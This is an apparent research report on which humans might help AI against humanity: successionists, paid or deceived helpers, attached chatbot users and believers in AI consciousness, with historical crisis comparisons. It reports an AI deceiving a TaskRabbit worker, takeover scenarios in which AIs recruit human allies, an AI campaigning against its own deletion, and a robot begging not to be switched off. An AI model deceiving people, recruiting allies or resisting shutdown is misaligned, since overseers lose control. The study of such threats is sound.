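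Resignation seems to be more common among AI developers than enthusiasm for replacing humans. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, says that many people in the industry quietly assume humans will lose their leading role in the world. Companies that let AI make decisions will outcompete those that wait for humans, so each company has a good reason to hand over a little more. Some who expect this think it will be good, while others dislike it but can't imagine a realistic alternative. Ball rejects the idea and calls himself a "human chauvinist".

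Many resigned people might welcome a halt. The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo as saying that some people in the San Francisco industry want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. These people are closer to Park and Tegmark's defeatists than to their collaborationists, and some might support a halt if a government made one look possible.

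Whether humans should hand control to AI became a public dispute in November 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises an Axios report that some Anthropic employees associated with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believe humans will and should safely hand over authority to AI. Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will absurd. In NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he says the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* adds that he distinguished between letting AI do complex tasks, such as designing drugs, and letting it govern people.

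The Axios report relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic's competitors benefit from the accusation. thezvi found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. Even if the report is accurate, a person who would leave some decisions to a trustworthy AI doesn't necessarily want humans to disappear. But thezvi argues that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping humans in charge of superintelligent AI, apart from not building it. If that is right, thousands of employees could help AI take control without deciding that it should.

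### Helping for money, promises or fear

People can also help AI out of self-interest. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky explains how this could matter even if AI systems were no smarter than humans. He supposes that they want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate with one another. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. But humans could switch off those computers, so the AIs would need somewhere safe to operate, which human allies could help provide.

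Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit human allies by manipulating, deceiving or threatening them, by making them rich, or by making genuine promises of better treatment once AI was in charge. He calls the details speculative and doesn't estimate how many people would agree to help.

Payment is the simplest way for an AI to get human help because the helper only has to trust it to make the next payment. Threats might work on a few people in important positions, but frightened people have a strong motive to go to the police. Deception could reach the most people. Someone who thinks she is working for an ordinary company hasn't sided with the AI and might be horrified to learn the truth. An AI could therefore have many helpers even if almost nobody belonged to a faction that supported it.

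An AI's promise to spare its helpers gives people little reason to help unless the AI looks likely to win. Suppose a woman thinks the AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning and would then spare one helper in four and nobody else. If humans won, helpers would go to prison. Helping raises her chance of survival only from 90 to 92.5 per cent and will probably put her in prison. If she thinks the AI has an 80 per cent chance, helping doubles her chance of survival, from 20 to 40 per cent. She also has to believe that the AI will keep its word when it no longer needs her. Wartime collaborators faced a similar calculation, though an occupying army usually needed local people for as long as it stayed.

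If many people helped an AI because they feared it would win, their help could cause its victory. This is a collective action problem, because everyone would be safer if all refused to help, but each person would be tempted to make a private deal.

### Scenarios, exercises and paid work

In takeover scenarios, the AI doesn't usually have a large human army. In the worse of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, an AI gains power mainly because officials and executives find its advice useful and come to trust it. The AI in the fictional part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also pays and manipulates people. The writers chose these events to make a danger vivid, so the events are evidence of what AI researchers find plausible, not of how real people would behave.

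Tabletop exercises involve only a few real people. The group behind *AI 2027* runs exercises in which participants play governments, AI companies and the AI systems themselves. In these games, a participant playing an AI who wants human help has to make a deal with a leader, because ordinary citizens have little or no role. The players also know that nobody will die or go to prison. The exercises can reveal possible deals that planners had missed, but they can't show how often people would accept them.

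There is better evidence that people will do ordinary paid work for AI. Before GPT-4's release in 2023, safety testers had it ask a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a test designed to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The model claimed to be a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the test. A researcher operated the website for the model, so it did not arrange the job alone.

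In 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Employees of a partner company, Andon Labs, restocked the shelves at Claude's request, and Claude had been told that they charged an hourly fee. These workers knew that the requests came from Claude. In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents hire people for physical tasks, and many thousands of people signed up, far more than the available jobs required.

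These people accepted small, legal jobs, much as a delivery driver accepts orders from an app, and they betrayed no one. But the cases show that many people wouldn't refuse a job just because the customer was an AI. If the public came to see AI as a mortal threat, such work could become shameful or illegal, and honest workers would stop unless they didn't know their customer was an AI.

### People who want to watch it burn

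Some people might help a dangerous AI because they are hostile to other humans. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines a future in which more people want to destroy humanity. The possible motives it lists include punishing humans for past evils, ending human suffering, feeling power over others, and giving AI a fresh start without humanity's flaws. It mentions the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement as an early group that openly favoured extinction, but the movement asks people to stop having children and doesn't advocate killing anyone.

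The best-known survey evidence on destructive wishes comes from Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023). *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* defines the need for chaos as a desire for a new beginning through the destruction of order and established structures. It uses eight American surveys from 2018 to 2022, with 10,921 participants in total. People rated their agreement with seven statements on a seven-point scale. One was "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". Another was about being unable to help thinking "just let them all burn" about political and social institutions. The statement closest to extinction was about fantasising that a natural disaster wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again.

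Most people rejected these statements. In a sample of 1,004 adults, the average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.22. That average is the same as answering 2 on every statement, on a 7-point scale where 4 is neutral. A person one standard deviation above the average would still disagree slightly overall.

Estimates of how many people have such feelings depend on the threshold researchers use. The abstract of an earlier version, *A Need for Chaos and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors*, said that chaotic motives had "some hold" in up to 40 per cent of Americans. Outside the Beltway's *Burn it All Down* reports that only 5 per cent were in the purely destructive category, while nearly a third showed the tendency to some degree. Five per cent of American adults would be about 13 million people, but there is no reason to think that close to that many would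 help to destroy humanity.

Surveys tend to exaggerate rare and extreme views because some people answer carelessly or as a joke, and even a few such answers can make up much of a small percentage. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) found that inattentive respondents and vague questions had inflated earlier estimates of Americans' support for political violence. Petersen and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adding statements worded in the opposite direction, and the distribution of scores barely changed. This helps rule out the possibility that the scores came from people who agree with everything, but not that they came from people who give shocking answers for fun.

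The surveys also measured people's willingness to share hostile rumours about politicians. A rise of one standard deviation in the need for chaos went with a rise of about 10 percentage points in that willingness. But sharing a rumour is much milder than violence, takes a second and carries little risk. Radicalisation researchers such as Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko treat radical opinions and radical actions as separate problems, because the great majority of people with extreme opinions never act on them. Even in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, only a small inner circle knew about the attack.

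People with a strong need for chaos may not want extinction at all. Petersen and colleagues argue that they hope to gain status when the existing order collapses, which would be impossible if everyone died. The need for chaos was strongest in people who sought dominance and felt that they had personally lost status. They might also oppose AI instead of siding with it, since they want to mobilise people against elites, and the heads of AI companies are an obvious elite. Petersen and colleagues don't consider the need for chaos a fixed trait, so mass unemployment caused by AI could increase it, but would also give the newly unemployed a reason to hate AI.

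A very small number of people would destroy civilisation if they could, even at great harm to themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). His argument holds even if they are rare. If one person in a million belonged to this group, there would be about 8,000 of them, and a technology that let any individual cause mass destruction would eventually reach one.

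AI could give such a person power he lacks today. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and gave it goals that included destroying humanity. It searched the web and posted on Twitter but achieved nothing. The user may well have been joking, but giving the same instruction to a far more capable system would be dangerous even as a joke. The person giving the instruction would, at least at first, be using AI as a weapon rather than siding with it.

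### How much a few people could do

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of people who would knowingly help AI against humanity. According to Landymore, the technologist Jaron Lanier, an outspoken critic of Silicon Valley, told the Wall Street Journal that the people who believe humans should get out of AI's way are few but hold positions of great influence. Lanier knows the industry well, but this is only his impression.

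Sutton is widely admired but, as Landymore points out, he doesn't run a large technology company. Page has more direct power because he and Sergey Brin together control about half the shareholder votes at Google's parent company. If Page still holds the view that others attribute to him, it matters more than the opinions of thousands of e/acc supporters on social media.

A small faction could matter where one person can do serious harm, even if it would have little effect on an election. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 at an AI company would secretly help an AI escape human control, and that 500 employees could each do so alone. The chance that at least one of them would is about 39 per cent. If the company gave only 50 people this access, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent. If helping the AI escape required two of those 50 to act together, the chance would be about 0.1 per cent.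 Ordinary security measures can therefore make a small faction much less dangerous without identifying any of its members. The calculation assumes that willing employees are distributed at random, but successionists meet one another at events like Faggella's and could recommend one another for jobs.

Open support for AI might help unite everyone else. According to Yeni Şafak, rival companies privately worry that talk of ceding control is worsening the political reaction against AI. A successionist who argues on television that human extinction would be fine gives opponents of AI a clear enemy. He could also make them suspect people who merely use AI or doubt that it is dangerous, which would divide the public further.

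### When the danger is near

Many successionists would probably abandon their view if they expected to die soon. The AI researcher at Faggella's symposium, who said over drinks that he was okay with extinction "on the cosmic level", was talking about an abstract future rather than his own family dying next week. Ball says he rejects the silent consensus because he could not look at his baby son if he submitted to it.

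A few people do act on such beliefs, even when it means their own death. In 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate group killed themselves because they expected to leave Earth on a spacecraft. They had lived together for years under strict rules, with little contact with their families. Most successionists have ordinary jobs and friends who disagree with them, so they would face much more pressure to change their minds.

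Self-interest could increase the number of people on AI's side during a crisis, even if most of its original supporters deserted it. As an AI came closer to winning, its promises would look more valuable and resistance more dangerous, so people who had never believed in its cause might start helping it. Because people sometimes come to approve of what they can't escape, some of these helpers might then persuade themselves that AI deserved to win.

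## People who might side with AI out of attachment or belief that it is conscious

Someone who loves a chatbot or believes it can suffer might object to switching it off even if they expect no reward and don't want AI to replace humanity, as successionists do. Chatbots have so many users that even a small share of them could outnumber the successionists.

### Beliefs about AI minds

A conscious being has experiences of some kind, and a sentient being can also feel good or bad. Surveys often don't distinguish the two. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about "subjective experience", which covers both.

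| Question about AI with subjective experience | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance that it exists now | 5% | 1% |
| Median chance that it will exist by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Median chance that it will exist by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Median chance that it will never exist | 25% | 10% |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% agree, 31% disagree | 17% agree, 59% disagree |
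| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 59% agree, 14% disagree | 46% agree, 25% disagree |

Both groups doubted that current systems have experiences but expected future systems to have them by the end of the century. Respondents disagreed more than the medians show. The public's mean estimate for current systems was 16 per cent, about three times the median, because a minority gave much higher figures.

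People are more sceptical when they picture a particular AI. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes a study in which participants imagined a video call in 2200 with Emma, a warm and friendly colleague who turns out to be an AI. The researchers told them that experts unanimously agreed Emma had real feelings, but 70 per cent still thought an ant had more of an inner life than Emma. Giving her a lifelike robot body, or an exact digital copy of a human brain, made little difference. However, people often predict their own reactions badly, and working with a real Emma for a year might affect them more than imagining it.

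Newer surveys also find many sceptics. In *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide*, published in Down To Earth, Caviola reports that 45 per cent of 1,202 American participants thought AI could never become conscious, while 23 per cent thought it possible. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 76 people who work on AI and 212 who don't, mostly in Europe. About half strongly rejected the idea that AI is or will become conscious. Loakman and Lin recruited participants through university mailing lists and social media, so the result may not hold for any wider population.

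*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) cites a 2023 national survey in which 20 per cent of Americans said that some AI systems were sentient. That doesn't show that this belief changes how they treat chatbots.

### Support for legal protection

In the same 2023 survey, 38 per cent of Americans supported legal rights for sentient AI. In June 2026, The Lion's *Poll* (2026) found that 11 per cent of registered voters said advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, while 77 per cent said it should always be a tool controlled by humans. Support was probably lower mostly because only the earlier survey asked people to suppose that the AI was sentient.

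People who build AI may be more open to the idea. Of the AI practitioners in Loakman and Lin's study, 42 per cent strongly rejected the claim that AI would ever need protections like human rights, 17 per cent rejected it less firmly and 21 per cent were neutral. The remaining fifth or so, around 15 people in this small sample, leaned towards it.

Support also depends on which right is proposed. Respondents in Dreksler and colleagues' survey were more likely to agree than disagree that an AI with experiences deserves respect, legal protection and the kind of care people give pets. They were much less willing to give it autonomy, citizenship or a vote. Strong majorities wanted it to be accountable for its actions. Respondents supported protecting its welfare far less than protecting animals or the environment, and about as much as protecting businesses.

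In the 2023 survey, 69 per cent of Americans supported a ban on developing sentient AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 7 per cent wanted both legal rights for sentient AI and a ban on developing it. These views are consistent, since anyone who expects sentient AI to be mistreated has good reason to hold both.

### Caviola's forecast of a divided society

Caviola, a psychologist who worked on several of these surveys, predicts that AI consciousness could become as divisive as abortion or climate change. He starts by arguing that it is hard to tell whether an AI is conscious. People infer that a dog feels pain because it behaves much as they do and has a similar nervous system. But AI systems learn from human writing, so they can describe feelings convincingly whether or not they have any. Experts can't settle the question either. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that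 computation could produce consciousness, while the philosopher David Chalmers thinks it could in principle.

People will then rely on their own impressions, and many will have formed bonds with AI. The number who already use AI for emotional or social purposes depends on the definition. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of American internet users did so in May 2026. When Pew Research Center asked about specific uses that year, one in ten adults said they used chatbots for emotional support, and fewer said they used them for companionship. Someone who asks for advice about an argument with her sister could count in the first survey without feeling attached to the chatbot.

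Other people will have strong reasons to deny that AI is conscious. If an AI worker had rights, its owner might have to pay it, let it rest or stop altering its personality, and customers would face higher prices. Caviola compares such denial to the way people play down the minds of the animals they eat. Some would also resist AI rights out of fear. His earlier essay *AI rights will divide us* points out that AIs are easy to copy, so if each copy had a vote, they could soon outnumber human voters.

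In the last step of his argument, Caviola says the issue isn't yet tied to any political party, but parties or religious leaders could make each position on it a sign of loyalty. *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society*, his newest statement of the argument, adds that the dispute could make regulation unstable and cause tension between countries. For example, a country that restricted the use of conscious AI might fall behind one that didn't.

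The philosopher Jonathan Birch expects something similar. Undark (2025) quotes his warning of "huge social ruptures", in which one side thinks the other is cruelly exploiting AI, and the other side thinks the first is deluded. He also told Undark that people in some subcultures already regard their AIs as part of the family and think they deserve rights. Birch has worked with Caviola on this subject, so their forecasts are not fully independent.

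The evidence is stronger for the early steps than for the later ones. The surveys clearly show uncertainty and disagreement, but Caviola himself says it is an open question whether bonds with AI make people believe that it is conscious. Political sorting has barely started. In the June 2026 poll, the same share of Democrats and Republicans, 11 per cent, thought AI should eventually be eligible for rights. Of Rainie and Husser's companion users, 33 per cent were Democrats and 32 per cent were Republicans.

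Age currently divides people more than party does. Among those aged 18 to 29, 21 per cent supported eventual rights for AI, and adults under 50 were more than twice as likely as those over 65 to use AI for emotional or social purposes. A dispute over AI rights might therefore divide generations before it divides Democrats and Republicans.

Leaders have begun to take positions, though. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes a message from Pope Leo XIV warning that "overly affectionate" chatbots could damage society as well as individuals. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Even if the issue becomes partisan, Caviola considers widespread violence unlikely, because most modern disputes over rights have not led to it.

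### Why the division might stay mild

People may do little about suffering they believe is real, as their treatment of animals shows. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 32 per cent of Americans said animals should have the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation. But in a 2023 Gallup poll, only 4 per cent called themselves vegetarian and 1 per cent vegan, so most people who supported equal rights for animals evidently still ate them.

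Caviola, Sebo and Birch (2025), in *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, draw lessons about AI from animals because psychological, social and economic pressures shape people's views of both. People's affection for particular animals doesn't extend far to others. They spend large sums on a sick dog and ignore the pigs on factory farms. They might likewise protect their own AI companion but not care about the systems that process invoices in a data centre. If so, many people would defend particular AIs out of attachment, but few would defend AI in general.

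The comparison with animals could also mislead because an AI, unlike a pig, can argue fluently for its freedom, in private, to someone who already trusts it. A few members of the animal movement break into laboratories and farms to free animals, so weak concern among the majority doesn't rule out drastic action by a minority.

In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, Bales and Gabriel (2026) argue that another way to avoid conflict is for people to deliberate and agree on policies while still disagreeing about whether AI is conscious. If that fails, they may find a compromise that gives each side something. One possible compromise is a rule against designing chatbots to claim feelings. People who think such claims are false could support it to prevent deception, while people who think AI might one day suffer could support it because it would make a real complaint easier to recognize.

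A ban on building conscious AI is another option, since it would spare AI from suffering and humans from a dangerous rival. In 2023, 69 per cent of respondents supported one, but Dreksler and colleagues found no majority for it when they asked about developers or about governments. Bales and Gabriel concede that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain. Deliberation might work for a gradual change but would help little if a government had to decide within days whether to shut a system down.

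### What people do when an AI objects

Researchers have also given people the chance to switch off or harm a machine. Horstmann and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, most of them students in Germany, spend a short time with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a weekly schedule and answering questions about likes and dislikes. The robot behaved either sociably, with jokes and personal remarks, or like a plain machine. Afterwards the experimenter told participants they could switch it off if they wanted to.

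For about half the participants, the robot then begged them not to switch it off and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this left it on. The other 30 switched it off but took about twice as long as people whose robot had stayed silent. Some of those who left it on felt sorry for it or didn't want to go against its wishes, while others feared doing something wrong. The sociable robot was more likeable, but people hesitated longest when the machine-like robot objected, perhaps because its plea was unexpected.

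Thirteen out of 43 is 30 per cent, but with so few people the true figure could easily be anywhere from a fifth to nearly a half. The experimenter also gave people a choice rather than an order, and leaving the robot on harmed nobody. The study therefore shows that a plea can make people hesitate to switch off a machine they have known for only a few minutes, but not that anyone would accept a danger to other people for its sake.

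In an experiment by Carter Allen and Caviola, which Caviola summarises, participants played three rounds of a game with a chatbot and could earn a little more money by "harming" it. If they did, it described its pain at length and begged them to stop. On average, participants harmed it in about 1.8 of the three rounds and gave up the extra money in the other 1.2, even though they rated its capacity to suffer at only 9.5 out of 100 before the game and 15.1 afterwards. Many said that harming it was "just wrong" or a sign of bad character.

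People can therefore spare an AI without believing it is conscious, so surveys of belief are a poor guide to how many would hesitate to switch one off. But participants still took the money in most rounds, and the sums were small. The stakes in a real emergency would be far higher on both sides, since users might lose a companion of several years and other people might die.

### The protests over GPT-4o

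Users' reaction to the loss of GPT-4o is the clearest example of attachment leading to collective action. Many people found the model unusually warm, and when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Some described the change as a bereavement. Within about a day, OpenAI agreed to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers.

Huiqian Lai's study of 1,482 social media posts about OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o found that people were angry mainly because they had built their work around the model or formed a bond with it. Lai argues that taking away users' choice turned their separate complaints into a collective protest about rights. Protesters mostly claimed a right to keep a product they depended on, although some also spoke of the model as a being that OpenAI was killing.

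OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that could still mean several hundred thousand people. A petition to keep the model gathered roughly 20,000 signatures, and some protesters asked OpenAI to release it publicly so that they could run it themselves, but this time the company did not give in.

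By then several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged relatives to kill themselves or had worsened their mental illness. Many users kept defending the model. They could reasonably say that it had helped them and that the company should add safeguards instead of removing it. Still, their reaction suggests that attached users may keep supporting an AI despite reported harm to strangers, at least while the cause of that harm is disputed.

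The protests also show how quickly attached customers can influence a company. OpenAI had a commercial reason to please them, and keeping an old model running for paying users was cheap. A government trying to contain a dangerous system would have much stronger reasons to refuse such demands, but it could face the same anger from far more people if it shut down the most popular chatbots.

### Groups that campaign for AI rights

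Organised campaigns for AI are tiny by comparison. The United Foundation of AI Rights, founded by the Texan businessman Michael Samadi and a chatbot called Maya, told the Guardian in August 2025 that three humans and seven AIs led it. Maya said it wanted to protect AIs from "deletion, denial and forced obedience". The group claimed only that some AI might be conscious.

The Sentient AI Protection and Advocacy Network urges governments to prepare laws for the possibility of sentient AI and scores countries on how ready they are. Another group, People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners, appeared about a decade before today's AI companions and attracted little support.

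These groups' demands have different consequences for human safety. A law against needless cruelty to AI would leave humans in charge, but freedom from forced obedience would mean people could no longer insist that an AI follow orders. Freedom from deletion would remove a last resort against an AI that became dangerous. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) warns that a right to continued existence could eventually endanger humanity if enforced indiscriminately.

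### Wanting AI treated well and wanting it to win

People can want AI to be treated well without wanting it to prevail over humans. Opponents of the death penalty don't want murderers to go free, and a dog lover may agree that a dog that has mauled a child should be put down. Dreksler and colleagues' respondents apparently made this distinction when they supported respect and legal protection for conscious AI but resisted giving it political power. Most of the public also thought conscious AI would be more dangerous to humanity, so believing that AI is conscious could make some people more afraid of it.

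People with good intentions can still help a hostile AI. Caviola notes that those who believe in AI sentience might oppose training AI to share human values because they regard this as brainwashing. Chatbots have already shown that they can persuade people on political issues, and a deceptive AI could use the same skill to encourage belief in its sentience and win more freedom. Its supporters would think they were protecting a victim, and might not realise they had helped it take power until nobody could reverse the result.

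A shutdown would reveal some of these differences. Suppose a government ordered a company to switch off a popular model because tests showed that it could escape human control. Someone who only wanted the AI treated well could accept this if the company stored a copy and restarted it once it was safe, since the shutdown would then be more like sleep than death. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly out of concern for their possible welfare. Someone who believed the tests and still demanded that the model keep running would be putting its interests, or her own attachment to it, above other people's lives.

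Observers would find it hard to tell these people from users who doubted the tests, since both could sign the same petition against the shutdown. Most could only complain, but a few might have much more effect by hiding copies of a downloadable model or helping the AI from inside the company.

If Pew Research Center is right that one in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support, about 27 million people do. If one in 100 of them defied a shutdown, that would be 270,000 people, enough to keep many copies of a model running. The one in 100 is only an illustration, and the real figure could be far lower.

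Halting the development of new AI systems would provoke much less of this resistance than a shutdown, because people could keep the companions they already had. Campaigners could therefore lose fewer potential allies by asking for a halt. But a halt would not help if the dangerous system was one that people already used.

If an AI attacked people, its defenders would first have to decide who was to blame. *AI Prejudice is on the Rise*, a blog post by an advocate of AI rights, argues that people should blame the executives, researchers and investors who make decisions about AI, rather than the AI systems, which had no say in those decisions. The post discusses issues such as data centres' water use, but people could also use its reasoning to excuse an attack. A supporter might say that the company had trained the AI to be violent, or that the AI was resisting slavery.

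Most companion users could stay loyal to both sides more simply, by condemning the attacker and insisting that their own AI had nothing to do with it, as dog owners do when someone else's dog mauls a person. That claim would be plausible if the two AIs were different models, but much harder to maintain if the attacker was another copy of the model they talked to every night. In that case, some would presumably feel betrayed. Others might ask their companion what had happened and believe its answer.

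No published survey seems to have asked attached users, or people who think AI is conscious, whether they would accept the loss of an AI they believed was dangerous to everyone. The question about rights in the June 2026 poll doesn't mention danger, and the 2018 robot wasn't dangerous. Caviola suggests testing how seriously people take AI's feelings by seeing what they would sacrifice for it. Researchers could go further by giving volunteers an AI companion for several months, then telling them that leaving it on would put other participants' money at risk. Volunteers who believed the warning and still left the companion on would be the closest researchers have come to measuring a group that sides with AI out of attachment.

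## Historical cases of publics facing a common threat

No one has yet observed people choosing between an AI they value and everyone's safety, but people have faced other shared threats to their lives. Each resembles AI in some ways but not others.

### Sudden disasters

Sociologists who study disasters have found little of the panic that films usually show. Quarantelli (2001) reports in *The Sociology of Panic* that panic is rare and brief and usually involves only a handful of people. According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical importance. Clarke (2002) reports that investigators found little chaos even in German and Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm.

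Journalists have sometimes reported panics that didn't happen. In 1938 an American radio drama presented a Martian invasion as news. Newspapers described people fleeing wildly, but only 12 per cent of the audience believed the story at all. Swedish radio later broadcast a fictional report of a nuclear accident, and within an hour other media were describing widespread panic. A survey found that fewer than 10 per cent of the audience believed the report, fewer than 1 per cent acted on it and nobody fled. Early reports of public panic over an AI accident would therefore deserve some suspicion.

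People in real danger often help strangers. On 7 July 2005, bombs on three London trains and a bus killed 52 people. The psychologist John Drury and his colleagues collected dozens of accounts from survivors. In *20 years since the London bombings*, Drury (2025) recalls that passengers who had never met described a sense of "we-ness" after the explosions. They shared water, tied tourniquets and worked together to remove train doors. Professional rescuers took more than 15 minutes to reach them.

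Survivors who agree to talk may remember more kindness than there was. But Quarantelli describes similar findings from a nightclub fire that killed 160 people, where cooperation was more common than selfishness. Drury argues that the passengers became a group because they were in the same situation. If an AI system suddenly cut off a city's power, neighbours would probably help one another for the same reason. But the passengers had obvious and useful things to do, and didn't have to agree on a policy first.

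This sense of togetherness tends to fade. *Group processes in community responses to flooding* reports surveys of York residents 8, 15 and 21 months after the city flooded in December 2015. Residents' sense of common fate and shared identity declined across the surveys. In interviews with 19 residents, people linked the decline partly to a feeling that some had received more help than others. Commemorations and continued support from neighbours helped preserve some groups.

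Disasters caused by technology can divide a community from the start. In *Contamination, Corrosion and the Social Order*, the sociologist William Freudenburg contrasts the "therapeutic" communities that often form after natural disasters with the "corrosive" ones that tend to follow technological disasters. One reason is that people can't easily see contamination or tell when the danger has ended. In Centralia, Pennsylvania, a fire has burned in the coal mines under the town since 1962. Residents fought bitterly over how dangerous it was, although it had killed nobody and no one had proved that it had damaged their health. Most eventually left.

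Lawsuits can prolong the conflict. *Disaster, Litigation, And The Corrosive Community* (Picou, Marshall and Gill, 2004) found that litigation after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska was a major source of stress and of the feeling that the community had been damaged. An AI accident could follow either pattern. A blackout with an obvious cause would be more like the London bombings, while an AI system that might have left hidden copies of itself would be more like the Centralia fire, because nobody could be sure the danger was over.

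### The rally after 11 September 2001

The largest rally effect in American polling history followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Moore (2002) tracked it for a year in *Rally Effect of 9/11 Terrorist Attacks Virtually Gone*.

| Measure | Shortly before the attacks | High point in autumn 2001 | September 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of President George W. Bush | 51% | 90% | 66% |
| Approve of Congress | 42% | 84% | 52% |
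| Trust the government on international problems | 68% | 83% | 71% |
| Trust the government on domestic problems | 60% | 77% | 63% |

Most of the increase came from people outside Bush's party. Between early September and early November, his approval rose from 27 to 78 per cent among Democrats and from 87 to 99 per cent among Republicans, according to Gallup. The gap between the parties shrank from 60 points to 21.

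Rallies usually fade much faster. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, George H. W. Bush's approval rating rose 14 points, but Gallup (2001) found the effect lasted only eight weeks. George W. Bush lost about six points every three months, according to Gallup's *Bush Approval Ratings One Year After the Peak* (2002). By October 2003, National Review (2003) considered his rally over.

People who knew little about politics rallied most behind President Bush. The Monkey Cage (2008), a political science blog, describes Jonathan Ladd's analysis of people surveyed in both 2000 and 2002. Bush's ratings rose among less politically aware people regardless of their earlier views on defence. The rise was smaller among more aware people and depended on whether they already agreed with his defence policy. After an AI attack, people who had never followed the AI debate might similarly rally behind a president,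 while those who had followed it might judge the president by their existing views.

A rally in public support gives leaders freedom to act, but they decide how to use it. Six weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress gave the government broad new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, which passed the Senate 98 to 1. After an AI attack, a president could use the same freedom to halt dangerous projects, or to speed them up on the grounds that the country needed stronger AI to defend itself, and the public might support either choice.

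National unity also excluded some people. The FBI recorded 28 hate crime incidents against Muslims in 2000 and 481 in 2001. After an AI attack, people might turn on AI company employees, or on immigrants from a country they blamed. An AI attack would start suddenly, as the 11 September attacks did, but the AI might come from an American company with millions of customers, whereas the 2001 attackers were foreigners whom almost no Americans defended.

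### Do foreign threats still unite Americans?

The political scientist Rachel Myrick (2021) tested whether foreign threats reduce division between the American parties. She first examined speeches in Congress about 30 countries that had triggered security crises for the United States since 1873. She measured how partisan the speeches were by how often a computer program could correctly identify the speaker's party from the words used. Crises were associated with slightly less partisan speech in the early period, mostly because of a few crises before 1940, but the association later disappeared.

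Myrick then compared 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012 with the dates of crises. The gap between the parties' approval of the president narrowed by about 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations during a crisis. Half of that effect had disappeared by the next survey, often only a week or two later. Election years widened the gap by two to four times as much as crises narrowed it.

Her third study was a June 2019 experiment with 2,500 Americans. Some read a warning about China from "nonpartisan experts", others read the same warning from the Trump administration, and a control group read nothing. The gap between Democrats and Republicans in how threatening they found China was about a third as large among those who read the experts' warning as in the control group. It was twice as large among those who read the Trump administration's warning, because Republicans became more worried and Democrats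 did not. Neither warning clearly reduced the parties' dislike of each other.

Other researchers ran a similar experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans and added a warning from the Biden administration. This time, the warning increased support for tough policies towards China in both parties, whoever gave it. By then, Democrats and Republicans largely agreed that China was a threat. But their dislike of each other still didn't fall on any of four measures.

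Schwartz and Tierney (2025), in *Us And Them*, found that vivid foreign threats did not reduce polarisation on their own, but did when policymakers agreed about them. That combination also made people more willing to break norms on the use of force. If the same is true of AI, leaders of both parties would need to issue the warning together to reduce polarisation, and they might then win support for harsh measures as well as sensible ones.

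American politicians reacted very differently to attacks in 2001 and 2021. Inside Elections' *RIP, Rally ’Round the Flag* describes close to 150 members of Congress from both parties singing together outside the Capitol on the evening of 11 September. In August 2021, an attack in Kabul killed 13 American servicemembers. Within hours, several Republicans who already blamed President Joe Biden for the chaotic withdrawal from Afghanistan called for him to resign. After an AI disaster, the opposition could blame a president who had dismissed warnings or rejected regulation.

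Publics in some countries still rally behind their leaders when threatened. Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 threatened Ukraine's existence as a country. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that trust in President Volodymyr Zelensky rose from 37 per cent shortly before the invasion to 90 per cent in May. By December 2024 it had fallen to 52 per cent, although the war continued.

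### COVID-19

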